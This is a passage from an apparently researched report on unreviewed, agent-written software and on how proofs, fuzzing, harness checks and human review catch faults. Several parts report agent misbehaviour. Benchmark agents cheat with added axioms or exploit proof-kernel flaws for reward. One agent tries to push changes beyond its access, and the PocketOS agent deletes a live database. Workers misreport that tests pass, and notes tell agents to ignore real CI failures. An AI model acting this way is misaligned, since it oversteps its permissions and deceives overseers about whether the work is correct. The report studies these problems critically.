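McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day on tokens per engineer could improve its factory. At 20 working days a month, $1,000 a day comes to $20,000 per engineer, slightly more than Carlini's whole compiler cost, or $60,000 for the team of three.

The figure is a target, and McCarthy doesn't report what the team spends. Willison found the method much less interesting at that price, because only a company with very profitable products could afford it. He hoped others could use the same ideas for much less money. A $200-a-month subscription was enough for his own experiments, although he doesn't run simulated testers around the clock.

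Another Hacker News commenter had noticed that agents write messier code when nobody inspects it, and warned that each new feature then takes more tokens. If that is right, high spending could come from a neglected codebase as well as from thorough testing.

### Who is responsible for unread code?

The Stanford analysis discusses who would be liable if an access-control system failed because of an error no human had seen: the engineers who designed the factory, the company whose model wrote the code or the company that sold the product. According to the analysis, existing rules on product liability, professional licensing and warranties were not written for software that nobody has reviewed.

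Disclosure is a separate problem. StrongDM could truthfully tell a customer that agents wrote a product, that other agents tested it against copies of the customer's services, and that its satisfaction score was high enough. But no industry standard defines a sufficient score, and auditors have no established way to check one. Most software contracts still use "AS IS" wording, which disclaims responsibility for faults. Customers who accept this wording now take on the risk of unreviewed code, and nothing in it indicates that the risk has changed.

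*Built by Agents* suggests a new kind of warranty, tied to satisfaction scores, the range of scenarios and the accuracy of the simulated services. It found no company offering one and expects insurers and investors to resist. As the contractor example shows, a promise of 97 percent satisfaction would not cover the one failure the customer cares about most, so a warranty for access-control software would also have to list things that must never happen.

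Stanford Law School probably exaggerates in describing a process in which nobody looked at the work, because the team chose the scenarios and decided when the results were good enough. A customer could reasonably ask why the team left out a particular scenario, but the answer would be hard to find if the team kept no record of those choices.

### HumanLayer goes back to reading code

HumanLayer stopped reading its agents' code for four months, starting in July 2025, the same month StrongDM's team started. According to *Why Software Factories Fail* (Horthy, 2026), the eventual failure was so damaging because someone had to relearn the code while users faced an outage. Better prompts, further research by agents and attempts to reproduce the problem had not solved it.

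Horthy blames the way companies train coding models. Training typically rewards a model when its change passes hidden tests, and doesn't penalize it if the design makes the next change harder. The resulting problems may appear months later, when they are difficult to trace to one decision. StrongDM's scenarios have the same limitation, because they test what the software does now and don't measure how hard it will be to change.

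Horthy admits that the available benchmarks can't prove this broader claim. HumanLayer also began with the weaker models of mid-2025. It sold a workspace where people review agents' plans and code, so Horthy had a commercial reason to favor human review. But he describes a serious mistake at his own company, and the explanation fits what Kelley and others feared for Bun.

HumanLayer brought code review back and tried to make it quicker. People now agree on the product's behavior, the architecture and the main parts of the program before an agent writes a large change, while small changes can still go straight to the agent. In August 2026, Horthy still doubted that automatic checks and AI review could replace engineers who read code, according to AI Engineer's *Dex Horthy*. Factory, which McCarthy had listed among the companies building software factories, bought HumanLayer in November.

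Mechanical Orchard's *The Software Dark Factory* defends using StrongDM's two rules to modernize old systems, and a team at OpenAI has made human review optional. Osmani would keep a person involved in anything that touches logins, which would rule out StrongDM's method for the kind of software it makes.

### After Delinea bought StrongDM

Delinea (2026), which also sells access-control software, announced on January 15 that it had agreed to buy StrongDM. A member of the lab pointed out that this was three weeks before McCarthy's post, to rebut the charge that the team was advertising itself to buyers. Willison had heard that the purchase was about the core business and unrelated to the lab.

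The deal closed on March 5. *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026) presents the deal's value as StrongDM's ability to decide whether to allow each action at the moment it happens, and doesn't mention the software factory. But at least one of the lab's products became part of Delinea's platform: StrongDM ID, which gives agents identities that other systems can verify.

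Delinea soon connected that platform to a system for human approval. Yubico (2026), which makes hardware security keys, announced the joint system in March for software factories and other work by agents. Before an agent takes a risky step, such as releasing new software, a person has to approve it with a physical key. This partly answers the question of responsibility because it records who allowed the release, but it doesn't show whether that person read or understood the code.

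*How to build your own software factory*, a later essay by someone involved in the lab's original work, advises teams to check results independently of what an agent claims and to have people "move upstream" to earlier decisions.

In September, Delinea began using Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 to look for security flaws in its own code, including the code that decides who gets access. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Delinea joins Anthropic project to test identity security* that the model's findings go through the same process as those of human researchers, and that the company turns repeated problems into coding standards and automatic checks. Delinea had security reviews and attack tests before it added the model.

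Delinea does not say in any of these announcements whether it builds any product under the lab's two rules, or what became of the three engineers. It plans to publish advisories about flaws in its products, which could supply part of the missing defect record if Delinea also identified the code that no person had read.

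## A compression library with a machine-checked proof

In early 2026, Claude wrote a compression library called lean-zip and proved that it returns data intact, a kind of proof that StrongDM's scenarios can't provide. The library is a new version of zlib, a widely used C library. Kim Morrison ran the experiment at Lean FRO, a nonprofit that develops Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs that a computer checks.

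The main account is *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026). He has an interest in Lean's success, but the code and the proof are public. Claude, with little human guidance and no special training in proving theorems, wrote a readable Lean version of the zlib format, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then proved theorems about it. Pant (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, says in the talk *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* that the conversion took about a week and the proof has 32,000 lines. Neither account gives the cost.

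### How a proof differs from a test

Suppose a simple compressor replaces each run of identical bytes with a count and one copy of the byte, so "aaaab" becomes "4a1b". It stores the count in a single byte, which can hold numbers from 0 to 255. If a file contains a run of 300, the count wraps around to 300 − 256 = 44, and decompressing the file gives back 44 copies instead of 300.

A thousand tests on ordinary text would probably pass, because ordinary text rarely contains such long runs. Nobody can test every file, since the number of possible 100-byte files alone has 241 digits.

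A proof deals with all files at once:

1. An empty file compresses to nothing, which decompresses to an empty file.
2. Take a file whose first run is n copies of some byte, and assume that the rest of the file survives compression and decompression. The compressor stores n and the byte. The decompressor writes the byte n times and then restores the rest, so the whole file survives.
3. Every file is a finite series of runs. Starting from the empty file and repeating step 2 covers them all.

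Step 2 works only if the decompressor reads the same n that the compressor counted, and it doesn't when n is more than 255. An agent trying to prove the theorem gets stuck there. It can then fix the program by splitting long runs, or weaken the theorem by adding the condition that no run is longer than 255 bytes. Either change lets the agent complete the proof, so a person has to check which one it made.

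### The round-trip theorem

Without Lean's notation, the main theorem about lean-zip in February was:

For all data smaller than 1 GiB, at every compression level, decompress(compress(data)) = data

The limit of 1 GiB, about 1.07 billion bytes, is a condition of the same kind. De Moura explains that it caps the "fuel" Claude used in the proof, a fixed allowance of steps that guarantees a calculation will end. He thinks a human engineer would probably have avoided the limit. The theorem doesn't cover larger files, which might still decompress correctly.

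Pant's plain-English version of the requirement, that decompressing compressed data returns the original, has no size limit, so it is slightly broader than what Claude had proved. By June, slides from Lean FRO (2026) showed a better theorem, which covers all data up to a maximum output size that the program calling the library now sets.

### Why nobody has to trust Claude's proof

Claude searched for the proof by trial and error, using commands called tactics, which break a goal into simpler ones. Lean turns the result into elementary logical steps, and a program called the kernel checks each one. The kernel is only a few thousand lines long, so experts can examine all of it. If Claude leaves out a case or misapplies a rule, the kernel rejects the proof.

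ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) points out that once the statement is right, it matters only that a proof exists, not what it contains. Nobody needs to read the 32,000 lines. A reviewer agent like those at Cursor or Bun may be persuaded by a bad argument or share the author's blind spots, but the kernel applies the same fixed rules to every proof.

The kernel can have faults too, though. In July, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) fixed one that let a specially constructed proof establish any statement, including false ones. Ramana Kumar had used it, with AI assistance, to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The developers say they fixed the fault an hour after receiving the report (quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). A different fault, fixed six days earlier, was found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol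 (Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1*).

Lean has other kernels, and a false proof would normally have to exploit a separate fault in each one to pass them all. One of these kernels, nanoda, didn't have the fault that Kumar found, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both that fault and an unrelated one in nanoda. Both faults are now fixed.

Nothing suggests that lean-zip's proof depends on such a fault, and people can recheck it with repaired kernels. The risk is greater when a team rewards agents for any proof the kernel accepts, because an agent then gets the same reward for exploiting a flaw in the kernel as for finding a valid proof.

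### A proved compressor that compresses nothing

Suppose an agent writes a compressor and a decompressor that both return their input unchanged:

compress(data) = data

decompress(data) = data

If compress and decompress both returned their input unchanged, decompress(compress(data)) would equal data for every file. The kernel would accept a very short proof of this, but the program would save no space. Requiring the output to be in zlib's format wouldn't guarantee any compression, because the format allows a program to store data uncompressed.

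Adding a rule that the output must always be shorter than the input would make the specification impossible to satisfy. There are eight files of three bits but only seven shorter ones, including the empty file, so at least two of the eight would have to share a compressed version, and the decompressor couldn't recover both. A better requirement is a maximum size for a set of typical files, which an ordinary test can check.

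The round-trip theorem would also hold if the compressor and decompressor implemented the zlib standard incorrectly in the same way. The decompressor would still recover the original data, but no other program could read the compressed files. Monperrus's compiler had a similar fault in its arrays. In lean-zip, zlib's old tests guard against such errors, but only for the files they contain.

Experts make mistakes in specifications too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems with human-written specifications. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. The specifications tended to be too weak, for example by leaving open what a program should do with invalid input.

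### Fuzzing finds two faults outside the proof

In April, the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond! published *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Its author had a Claude agent look for bugs in lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running the code on many generated inputs. The author first removed the theorems and documentation because the agent might have given up if it learned that the code had been proved correct. The agent's fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours.

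| Part of the software | What the agent found | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Compression and decompression | No memory faults | The round trip |
| Reader for ZIP archives | A tiny archive can crash the program | Nothing |
| Lean's runtime, the C++ code that all Lean programs need in order to run | A memory overflow | Nothing; the proof assumes that the runtime works |

The archive reader used the size recorded in a ZIP file without checking it. A 156-byte file could list its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and lean-zip would crash trying to reserve that much memory. The standard unzip program first checks the recorded size against the actual file.

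The fault in the runtime resembles the wrapped count in the simple compressor. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, including room for its own records. If a program asks for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number the runtime can handle, the total is 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes but reads the file as if it had reserved the full amount, so it can overwrite other memory. Every version of Lean 4 had this fault at the time, and a malicious ZIP file could trigger it.

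The clean result for the proved code is encouraging, but it owes much to Lean's own rules, which prevent most memory faults even in programs with no theorems. The fuzzers also tested mainly for crashes and memory faults, so they did not independently check the round-trip theorem. That theorem covers only files made by lean-zip's own compressor, whereas an attacker would make a file by hand.

7ASecurity's *zlib audit* (2026) allows a rough comparison with the original. The auditors called the C code "robust and well-engineered" but reported ten findings, including one of high severity and five suggestions for making the code harder to attack. zlib's maintainer fixed all ten. The audit also covered how developers build and distribute zlib, so the two counts aren't directly comparable.

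Users of lean-zip may also never run the proved code. The project's README, *lean-zip* by kim-em (Morrison's username), describes the package as a way to call the C versions of zlib and another compression library from Lean. Its basic examples call functions whose names differ from those in the theorem. A programmer who copies these examples is probably running the old C code, which the theorem doesn't cover.

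### Agents now prove small programs and some larger ones

Proving a program correct used to take far more work than writing it. ImperialViolet recalls that the engineers behind seL4, an operating system kernel with a correctness proof, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the code. In July 2026, the blog's author asked several models to prove detailed properties of one part of a decompressor. They took about 20 minutes and used a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. But they had to change the code to make it easier to prove, and the finished decompressor was ten times slower than the standard one.

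In 2025, the best systems completed 1 of CLEVER's 161 problems, each of which requires a specification, a program and a proof. Sosso and colleagues' agents, running on models from early 2026, completed up to 96.2 percent of the problems whose starting material had no errors. Under CLEVER's original scoring, their best result was 59 of 161, largely because an agent can't prove a sensible specification equivalent to a faulty one.

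CLEVER's programs are single functions. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 larger libraries adapted from real projects, with 2,705 specifications in total. The agents had 90 minutes to write each library and prove that it met all its specifications. GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting completed 27, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8, and Claude Sonnet 5 completed 2.

GPT-5.5 proved 87.3 percent of the individual specifications. Those it couldn't prove tended to depend on facts about the whole library, which it would have had to discover and prove first. The two Claude models were often still writing proofs when time ran out, and might have done better with a week, the time lean-zip's agent had. De Moura's claim in February that AI capability was no longer the barrier to verified software was too optimistic, at least for larger libraries.

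In five cases, agents replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one, which made the specifications easier to meet. They proved all 250 specifications this way, but only 201 with the original algorithms. The new programs did everything the specifications required, so this wasn't cheating, but they would have disappointed a user who cared about speed.

The grader rejected other attempts for cheating, which accounted for 14 percent of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to prove. It looks for tricks such as adding a convenient axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. An agent can also prove a theorem about one function and have the finished program run a different one.

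Researchers now need harder tests of formal reasoning. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes several older benchmarks as nearly solved and adds 2,045 programs with 11,533 candidate specifications. Some of the specifications are false, so an agent may have to prove that a program does not meet one.

### Ten agents build a small programming language

De Moura tried a team of agents on another project, Radix, which he describes in *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (2026). Ten Claude agents, each named after a computer scientist and given that person's specialty, built a small programming language in a weekend and proved 52 theorems about it. De Moura wrote none of the code. The fuzzing post credits ten agents with lean-zip, probably a mix-up with Radix.

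The proofs in Radix rule out replacing "e × 0" with "0", an optimization that looks obviously correct. If calculating e reads past the end of a list, the original program fails, but the optimized one continues with 0. A test would catch this only if it multiplied a failing expression by zero.

One agent also tried to upload changes to Lean's own repository. Proofs about a program don't restrict what an agent does while writing it, but this attempt failed because de Moura had given the agents access only to Radix.

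### The specification and the assumptions

Pant writes that "humans own the specification, and machines own the code and proof." Even if an agent drafts the specification, a person has to decide whether it describes what they want. For lean-zip, this means reading a theorem of a few lines, including its size limit, and the definitions it relies on.

People also have to review what the proof assumes. Lean can print the axioms behind a theorem, which would expose any that an agent had added to make the proof easier. It can't print the other assumptions, so someone has to find out whether the program calls the proved functions, which parts have no theorems, and which versions of the kernel, compiler and runtime it uses.

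That list can include another program. Cedar, an open-source language for access rules, has a specification in Lean, but customers use a version written in Rust. According to Pant, Cedar's developers run about 100 million random requests through both every night and compare the answers. The proofs apply to the Lean version, so customers still depend on tests to show that the Rust version gives the same answers.

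One of Cedar's rules is that the system must refuse a request if any policy forbids it, even if other policies permit it. StrongDM's contractor example needs a similar rule, that nobody with a closed account can open the database. A manager could read and approve that sentence without knowing Lean. A proof could then cover every possible order of approvals and closures, but it would still depend on Okta reporting closed accounts on time.

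## OpenAI's product written and tidied entirely by agents

Proving that code is correct doesn't show that it will be easy to change. Horthy's main complaint about unread code was that its design makes later changes harder. A team at OpenAI has been working on this problem since August 2025 while building a product for which agents write all the code and do most of the upkeep.

Ryan Lopopolo, who runs the team, describes the first five months in *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026). People may not write any code, so OpenAI's agent Codex writes the product, its tests, its documentation and the scripts that manage the repository. In the Latent Space interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo says he wanted to build agents that could do everything he does at work. If he couldn't write code, he reasoned, he would have to get the agent to do it.

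The product is a desktop application for office work other than programming, with hundreds of users inside OpenAI and a few outside testers. For the first month and a half, the work went ten times slower than if Lopopolo had written the code himself. Whenever Codex got stuck, the engineers split the task into smaller pieces and had Codex build the tools it lacked. After five months the repository held about a million lines, and the agents had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team grew from three engineers to seven.

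Lopopolo estimates that this took a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have taken. The estimate deserves some caution, because nobody built the product by hand for comparison and OpenAI sells Codex. The engineers couldn't have read all the code. A million lines in 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines per pull request, and each engineer was responsible for 3.5 pull requests a day. At ten seconds a line, reading them would have taken six and a half hours a day.

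### From a request to a merged change

Suppose a user reports that the export button does nothing when a document's title contains a slash. An engineer passes this on to Codex in a single prompt, and the work could go like this:

1. Codex starts its own copy of the application in a separate working folder. It controls the copy through the Chrome browser's debugging tools, so it can click, type and take screenshots.
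2. It gives a document such a title, clicks the button and records a video of nothing happening.
3. It searches the copy's logs and finds that the application took the slash for a folder name and tried to save the file in a folder that doesn't exist.
4. It changes the code, restarts the application, repeats the same clicks and records a second video, in which the file appears.
5. It opens a pull request, answers comments from reviewer agents and any people who look at it, and repairs the build if CI fails.
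6. It merges the change, or asks a person first if the change requires human judgment.

Each copy of the application has its own logs and performance measurements, so agents don't confuse their own faults with someone else's. The system deletes this data when the task is finished. Engineers can set goals that Codex can measure, such as a startup time below 800 milliseconds. Some runs last more than six hours, often while the engineers are asleep.

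A person can check the two videos much faster than the code. But Codex chooses what to film, and a video of a title with a slash doesn't show what happens with a colon, which Windows also forbids in file names.

The reviewer agents have written roles, such as front-end architect, reliability engineer and security engineer, according to Product Growth's *How PMs Ship 100K Lines of Code at OpenAI with Ryan Lopopolo*. At first the coding agent accepted every comment, and some changes were revised repeatedly without being resolved. The team then allowed the coding agent to postpone or reject comments, and told the reviewers to favor merging and leave out minor problems.

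Bun's reviewers were told nearly the opposite, to assume that the code was wrong. They could settle an argument by looking at the original Zig file. A reviewer of a new product has no original to compare against and can always think of something else to improve. Leaning toward merging stops the arguments but presumably lets more real faults through. Lopopolo gives no figures for either effect.

### A map instead of a manual

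Codex can use only information it can find while it works. If the engineers settle a design question in a chat, Codex can't find the decision, just as someone who joins the team three months later wouldn't know about it. The team therefore puts such decisions in the repository, along with facts about the customers and the plans for the next year.

The engineers first tried one large file of standing instructions, called AGENTS.md. It took up context-window space that Codex needed for the task. When the engineers marked everything as important, Codex had no way to pick out the rules that mattered, and nobody removed outdated rules.

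AGENTS.md is now about 100 lines long and serves as a table of contents. It points to a folder of design documents, plans for large changes with a record of decisions, a list of known shortcuts to fix later, and a grade for each part of the product. An agent working on the export button can follow the links it needs and ignore the rest. The instructions as a whole, though, are about 250,000 lines long, according to Product Growth.

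Automatic checks make sure the documents have the right structure and link to each other. A recurring "doc-gardening" agent looks for documents that no longer match what the code does and opens pull requests to correct them.

This works well when someone changed the code on purpose and forgot to update the document. But suppose a document requires exports to leave out deleted customers, and a regression puts them back in. The code is now wrong, and an agent that changed the document to match it would remove the best evidence of the fault. Lopopolo doesn't explain how the agent decides which of the two to trust. A team could reduce the danger by letting the agent edit descriptions of the code but not requirements.

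### Layers that code may not cross

Every area of the product, such as its settings, has the same six layers in a fixed order: types (which define the form of the data), configuration, repo, service, runtime and user interface. Code may depend only on layers earlier in that order, so a screen can use a service but not the reverse. Functions that every area needs, such as logging in, enter through one interface called Providers.

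Codex wrote linters, programs that inspect code without running it, to enforce this order. If an agent breaks the order, the check fails and the error message gives instructions for fixing the code. The rules restrict where code goes, but the agent can decide how to write it.

The order limits how far a mistake can spread and how much an agent has to read before it changes something. It also keeps different people's agents from interfering with each other. The application has about 500 packages, which is extreme for seven engineers, but Lopopolo told Latent Space that the number makes more sense if each engineer counts as ten to fifty.

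Early in the project, a designer wanted to demonstrate a feature for scheduling agents, and the scheduler ended up mixed into the code for the screen. Lopopolo decided to undo the change because he expected the team to regret keeping it. Designers now build only the part that users see, with no working feature behind it, only a click counter, so the team can find out whether people want the feature before engineers spend time on it.

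### Curly quotes and network timeouts

OpenAI's designers want curly quotation marks in text meant for users, but an agent might miss that request in a long file of instructions. So the build now fails whenever such text contains straight ones. Codex responds to the error by replacing them, so designers don't have to repeat the request.

The team treats faults the same way. When a missing timeout set off an alert, Lopopolo had Codex add one, so the program would stop waiting for a reply that never came. He also had Codex add a rule to the reliability document that every network call needs a timeout. The coding and reviewing agents both work from that document.

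One of the interviewers at Latent Space objected that a permanent rule may need exceptions that nobody thought of. The rule about quotation marks needs one for commands that users copy from the application into a terminal, because curly quotes can break them. An agent may dispute a reviewer's comment, but if a check fails the build, the agent would have to show users the broken command, find a way around the check or change it. Agents wrote the checks, and Lopopolo doesn't describe any safeguard that would stop an agent from weakening one.

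### Agents take over the Friday clean-up

Codex copies the patterns it finds in the repository, including bad ones, so a careless shortcut can soon spread through the code. For a while, the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but they couldn't keep up as the agents got faster.

They then wrote a set of "golden principles" that a machine can check. Two of these are to use a shared helper function instead of writing another, and to check the form of incoming data instead of guessing it. If a service sends a price as the text "12.50" and a JavaScript program adds 3 to it without checking, the result is "12.503".

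Background agents now regularly search the code for violations, update the grades and open small pull requests with repairs. A person can review most of these requests in under a minute, after which they merge automatically. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), notes on another interview, reports that the person gives a thumbs up or down, which the next clean-up takes into account. Every day, other agents read the records of the whole team's coding sessions to find out what information was missing, and add it to the repository.

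Cleaning up continuously is better than cleaning up once at the end, as Kyars's agent did, because agents writing new code have fewer duplicates to copy. But the cleanup agents look for violations of rules already written, so a bad design that breaks no rule will stay and spread. A minute is also very little time to notice that two helper functions an agent merged had behaved differently in some rare case. Several of Bun's regressions came from code that looked equivalent but behaved differently.

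### Merge now, correct later

Few checks can block a change from being merged into this repository. If a test fails only some of the time, agents often run it again instead of delaying the merge. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." He adds that this approach would be irresponsible for a team that produces less.

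Rerunning a failed test can hide a real fault. For example, a change might make a test fail in one run out of ten. If the agent may run the test twice, the test blocks the change only when both runs fail, which happens 1 percent of the time.

Mistakes do less harm here partly because merging a change doesn't send it to users. A person decides when to prepare a new version of the desktop application, and a person must approve a quick test of its main functions before it goes out. If an agent breaks the export button, it has until the next release to repair it. Lopopolo doesn't say whether the part of the application that runs in the cloud goes through the same approval.

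The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more damage it does. Tessl reports that by June 2026 each engineer was getting 70 pull requests merged a week. At that rate, seven engineers add 490 changes a week, and some of them will copy the faulty code or fail because they depend on it, as in Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests.

Some damage remains after faulty code is reverted. If a faulty export overwrites a customer's files or sends them to the wrong person, reverting the code won't recover the files or unsend them. Deleting a database column destroys data unless there is a backup, though adding one is easy to reverse. A sensible version of the policy would let agents merge most changes quickly and require approval for those that can delete data, move money or send something outside the company.

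Even that wouldn't cover what an agent does before it merges anything, such as when the agent at PocketOS deleted a live database. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports on a talk by Brian Yang, whose team at OpenAI built the advertising product in ChatGPT without human-written code. Yang listed slop and unsafe actions by agents among the problems. The team used sandboxes, several layers of tests and batched reviews of pull requests, and Yang advised others to adopt the method gradually.

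### Böckeler asks whether the product works

Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, responded on the software author Martin Fowler's website six days after Lopopolo's post. In *Harness Engineering - first thoughts* (Böckeler, 2026), she notes that all of the team's measures serve to keep the code in good order, but that the post doesn't explain how the team verifies that the product does what it should. She adds that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code.

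The first criticism goes slightly too far, because Codex does operate the application and check its own repairs. But the same agent decides what to try and what the right result would be, so a wrong result can pass its checks. For example, a chart of active customers could mistakenly include people who have closed their accounts, even though the code is in the correct layer, the data and formatting have been properly checked, and the video shows the chart appearing on the screen.

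*Harness engineering for coding agent users* (Böckeler, 2026) develops the point. Automatic checks reliably find duplicated code and broken boundaries between layers. Neither they nor reviewer agents reliably detect when an agent has misunderstood its instructions, and no check can establish correctness if nobody said clearly what they wanted. Böckeler calls checking how software behaves "the elephant in the room" and thinks teams trust AI-written tests too much.

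That describes OpenAI's arrangement fairly well. Codex wrote the tests as well as the code, and Lopopolo doesn't mention any tests hidden from Codex, as StrongDM's held-out scenarios are from its agents. People do turn users' complaints into acceptance criteria and check the outcome. In one case, a product manager wrote a description of a feature and had AI write tests for it, and the feature was in the application by the end of the week. Such tests are more useful than the coding agent's own if the product manager checks what they require.

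Böckeler also doubts that teams can easily apply these methods to older programs, since a new set of checks might produce an overwhelming number of warnings. Lopopolo agrees that starting from an empty repository mattered. He told Latent Space that some readers had simply given his post to an agent and asked it to rework their repositories. He called this "wildly effective" but offered no measurements.

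### Symphony assigns an agent to every ticket

In December 2025, each engineer had about 3.5 pull requests merged a day. A better model raised this to between five and ten in January, and the engineers were exhausted from switching between agents. Most could manage three to five sessions at once before they began to forget which agent was doing what.

The team's answer was Symphony, which OpenAI published early in 2026 and explained in a blog post in April. Symphony monitors the board where a team lists its tasks, or tickets, and gives every open ticket an agent and a separate workspace (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026, *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex*). It restarts agents that crash, and if one ticket depends on another, its agent waits. Agents can divide a large job into tickets and file new ones when they find other work worth doing. A product manager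 or designer can request a feature on the board and receive a video of it working, without opening the repository.

OpenAI published Symphony mainly as a specification that other people's agents can use to build their own version. One agent wrote the specification by describing the existing program, a second built a new program from the specification alone, and a third compared the two programs and corrected the specification. They repeated this until the specification reliably produced the same system. The Decoder's *OpenAI says human attention is the bottleneck* reports that outside developers have begun adapting Symphony to other companies' models.

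On some teams at OpenAI, merged pull requests rose sixfold in the first three weeks. Kotliarskyi and colleagues call pull requests a means to an end, and they don't report how many of the extra ones were useful. Engineers also could no longer correct an agent halfway through, and some results missed the point entirely. When that happens, a person can mark the ticket for "rework". Symphony then discards the whole attempt and starts again, ideally after the engineer has worked out which instruction or tool was missing. Engineers still work directly with Codex on ambiguous problems.

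OpenAI's descriptions of human review differ. In February, Lopopolo wrote that people could review pull requests but didn't have to. In the interview published in April, he said that most human review took place after the merge, when he read a sample of the code to see where the agents were struggling. The Symphony post describes people reviewing the results, and Symphony's specification lists "Human Review" as one possible end point for an agent's work but doesn't require any particular form of approval.

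These accounts are consistent if "review" often means looking at the result rather than the code. According to a copy of Symphony's README on ecosyste.ms, the agent provides test results, review comments, an analysis of the code's complexity and a video. Once someone accepts the change, the agent merges it. The README also warns that Symphony is a preview for "trusted environments". The team is between level 4 and level 5 on Shapiro's scale, since people still read some of the code.

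### How well the code has aged

Lopopolo admits that he has often lost track of what the code looks like. A teammate once replaced the connection Codex used to control the application while Lopopolo was using it, and he didn't know. He later told Tessl that he found this "shocking". The team meets for 45 minutes every day, largely to tell each other what has changed.

New engineers made the team faster within two weeks, because Codex could already use what the others had written down. Output has also kept rising, though by less than some reports suggest. Tessl gives an increase from 3.5 to 70 pull requests per engineer per week, but the first figure must be per day, since even seven engineers at 3.5 a week would have merged only about 540 in five months, not 1,500. Over a five-day week, 3.5 a day is 17.5, so the increase is fourfold instead of twentyfold.

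In February, Lopopolo wrote that nobody yet knew whether a codebase like this would stay coherent over several years. OpenAI's was a little over a year old in late 2026, and its *Engineering* page lists no post from late May to early November with a title that suggests a follow-up. The team hasn't published how many faults reach users or how often its agents have to repair their own work.

Such gaps are common. Zaninotto (2026), in *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*, examined 246 repositories and 57 publications and found almost no proper measurements. The exception was a test of one model in eight harnesses on the same 25 tasks. Completion rates ranged from 68 to 88 percent, a difference of five tasks, and the test provides little evidence about maintenance.

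Rising output can't settle the question either, because the team moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 over the same period, and a stronger model could get more done even in a codebase that was becoming harder to change. OpenAI could test this by giving one model the same tasks in copies of the repository from different months.

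## Agents that look after existing repositories every day

OpenAI's team designed its repository for agents from the start. Dan Holloran, a web developer, instead gave agents existing projects to maintain, including a blog, three web applications and a command-line tool. The agents have worked on these projects since June 2026, and Holloran alone reviews their output.

*I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) explains the routine. Five times a day, a Mac mini with no screen starts a Claude Code session that nobody watches. This session is the planner, and it takes up work in a fixed order:

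1. a main version that fails its own CI
2. open pull requests that fail CI
3. pull requests on which Holloran has commented
4. open issues, starting with the highest priority
5. ideas left over from earlier pull requests, which the planner files as new issues

The planner runs on Anthropic's Opus model and gives each task to a worker on the cheaper Sonnet. The worker gets a short brief and a fresh copy of the repository. It makes the change, runs the project's checks and sends the changed lines to a separate Opus reviewer, which is not given the worker's reasoning. They repeat these steps until the reviewer returns "No issues found". A worker can leave a finding unfixed, but it must list the finding with a reason in a comment on the pull request, and Holloran reads that list first.

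The agents use their own GitHub account, which can open pull requests but can't approve or merge them. The planner asks for Holloran's review only after every check has passed. If the main version is broken, one worker repairs it while the other pull requests wait. This prevents the agents from all patching the same fault, which Carlini's agents did with the Linux kernel. When a task depends on a decision only Holloran can make, the planner writes a numbered question in a file and assigns the task to him.

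One run in November opened 36 pull requests, and Holloran merged 33 of them within a few hours. If that took three hours, each one got about five and a half minutes. Holloran doesn't report the total for the five months or how many merged changes later caused problems, so the figures show that the fleet is productive but not how good the review is.

### "Tests pass" can mean several things

Two workers each reorganized a file that defines what CI runs on the same day, and both reported that the tests passed. Both pull requests failed CI within minutes, because some tests check the job names in that file. When Holloran asked the first worker how it had verified its work, it replied that it had read only the end of the output.

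Most of the false reports in *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact* (Holloran, 2026) came from workers that had honestly run the wrong checks. In one run, two of seven pull requests failed a test for duplicated code that only CI performs. Another project's CI checks the data types in test files, which its ordinary tests don't cover. In a third case, all 3,933 tests passed on the Mac mini, but one failed in CI, where a newer version of Node.js was fast enough to read a cookie in the same millisecond it was supposed to expire.

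Workers must now run exactly the commands that CI runs and paste the line of output that gives the test totals. To copy that line, a worker has to find the real end of the output, and Holloran can check the line against CI in a few seconds. A deceptive agent could still invent the line, but Holloran attributes the failures to careless summaries, and the rule suits that problem.

A pull request that has passed CI can also fail later without any change to its code. One passed at 03:13 and failed at 03:20 because somebody had published a security warning about a library in between. The planner therefore checks CI again just before it asks for a review.

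### Notes that told agents to ignore real faults

Like Carlini's agents, the planner keeps notes for later sessions, and after five months it had 98. Many help it decide whether a failed check points to a real fault or the check is "flaky", meaning it sometimes fails for unrelated reasons. *Flake or Failure?* (Holloran, 2026) describes two notes that were wrong.

The hosting company Netlify builds a trial copy of Holloran's sites for every pull request. For two of the sites, this build failed almost every time, so the planner wrote that the hosting was the cause and that agents should ignore the failures. Later, a pull request reached Holloran with every other check passing and a comment dismissing the failed build. But the log showed a real error. One file referred to another by a path that worked in development and in the tests but broke when the production build moved the files, so only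 Netlify's build could catch it.

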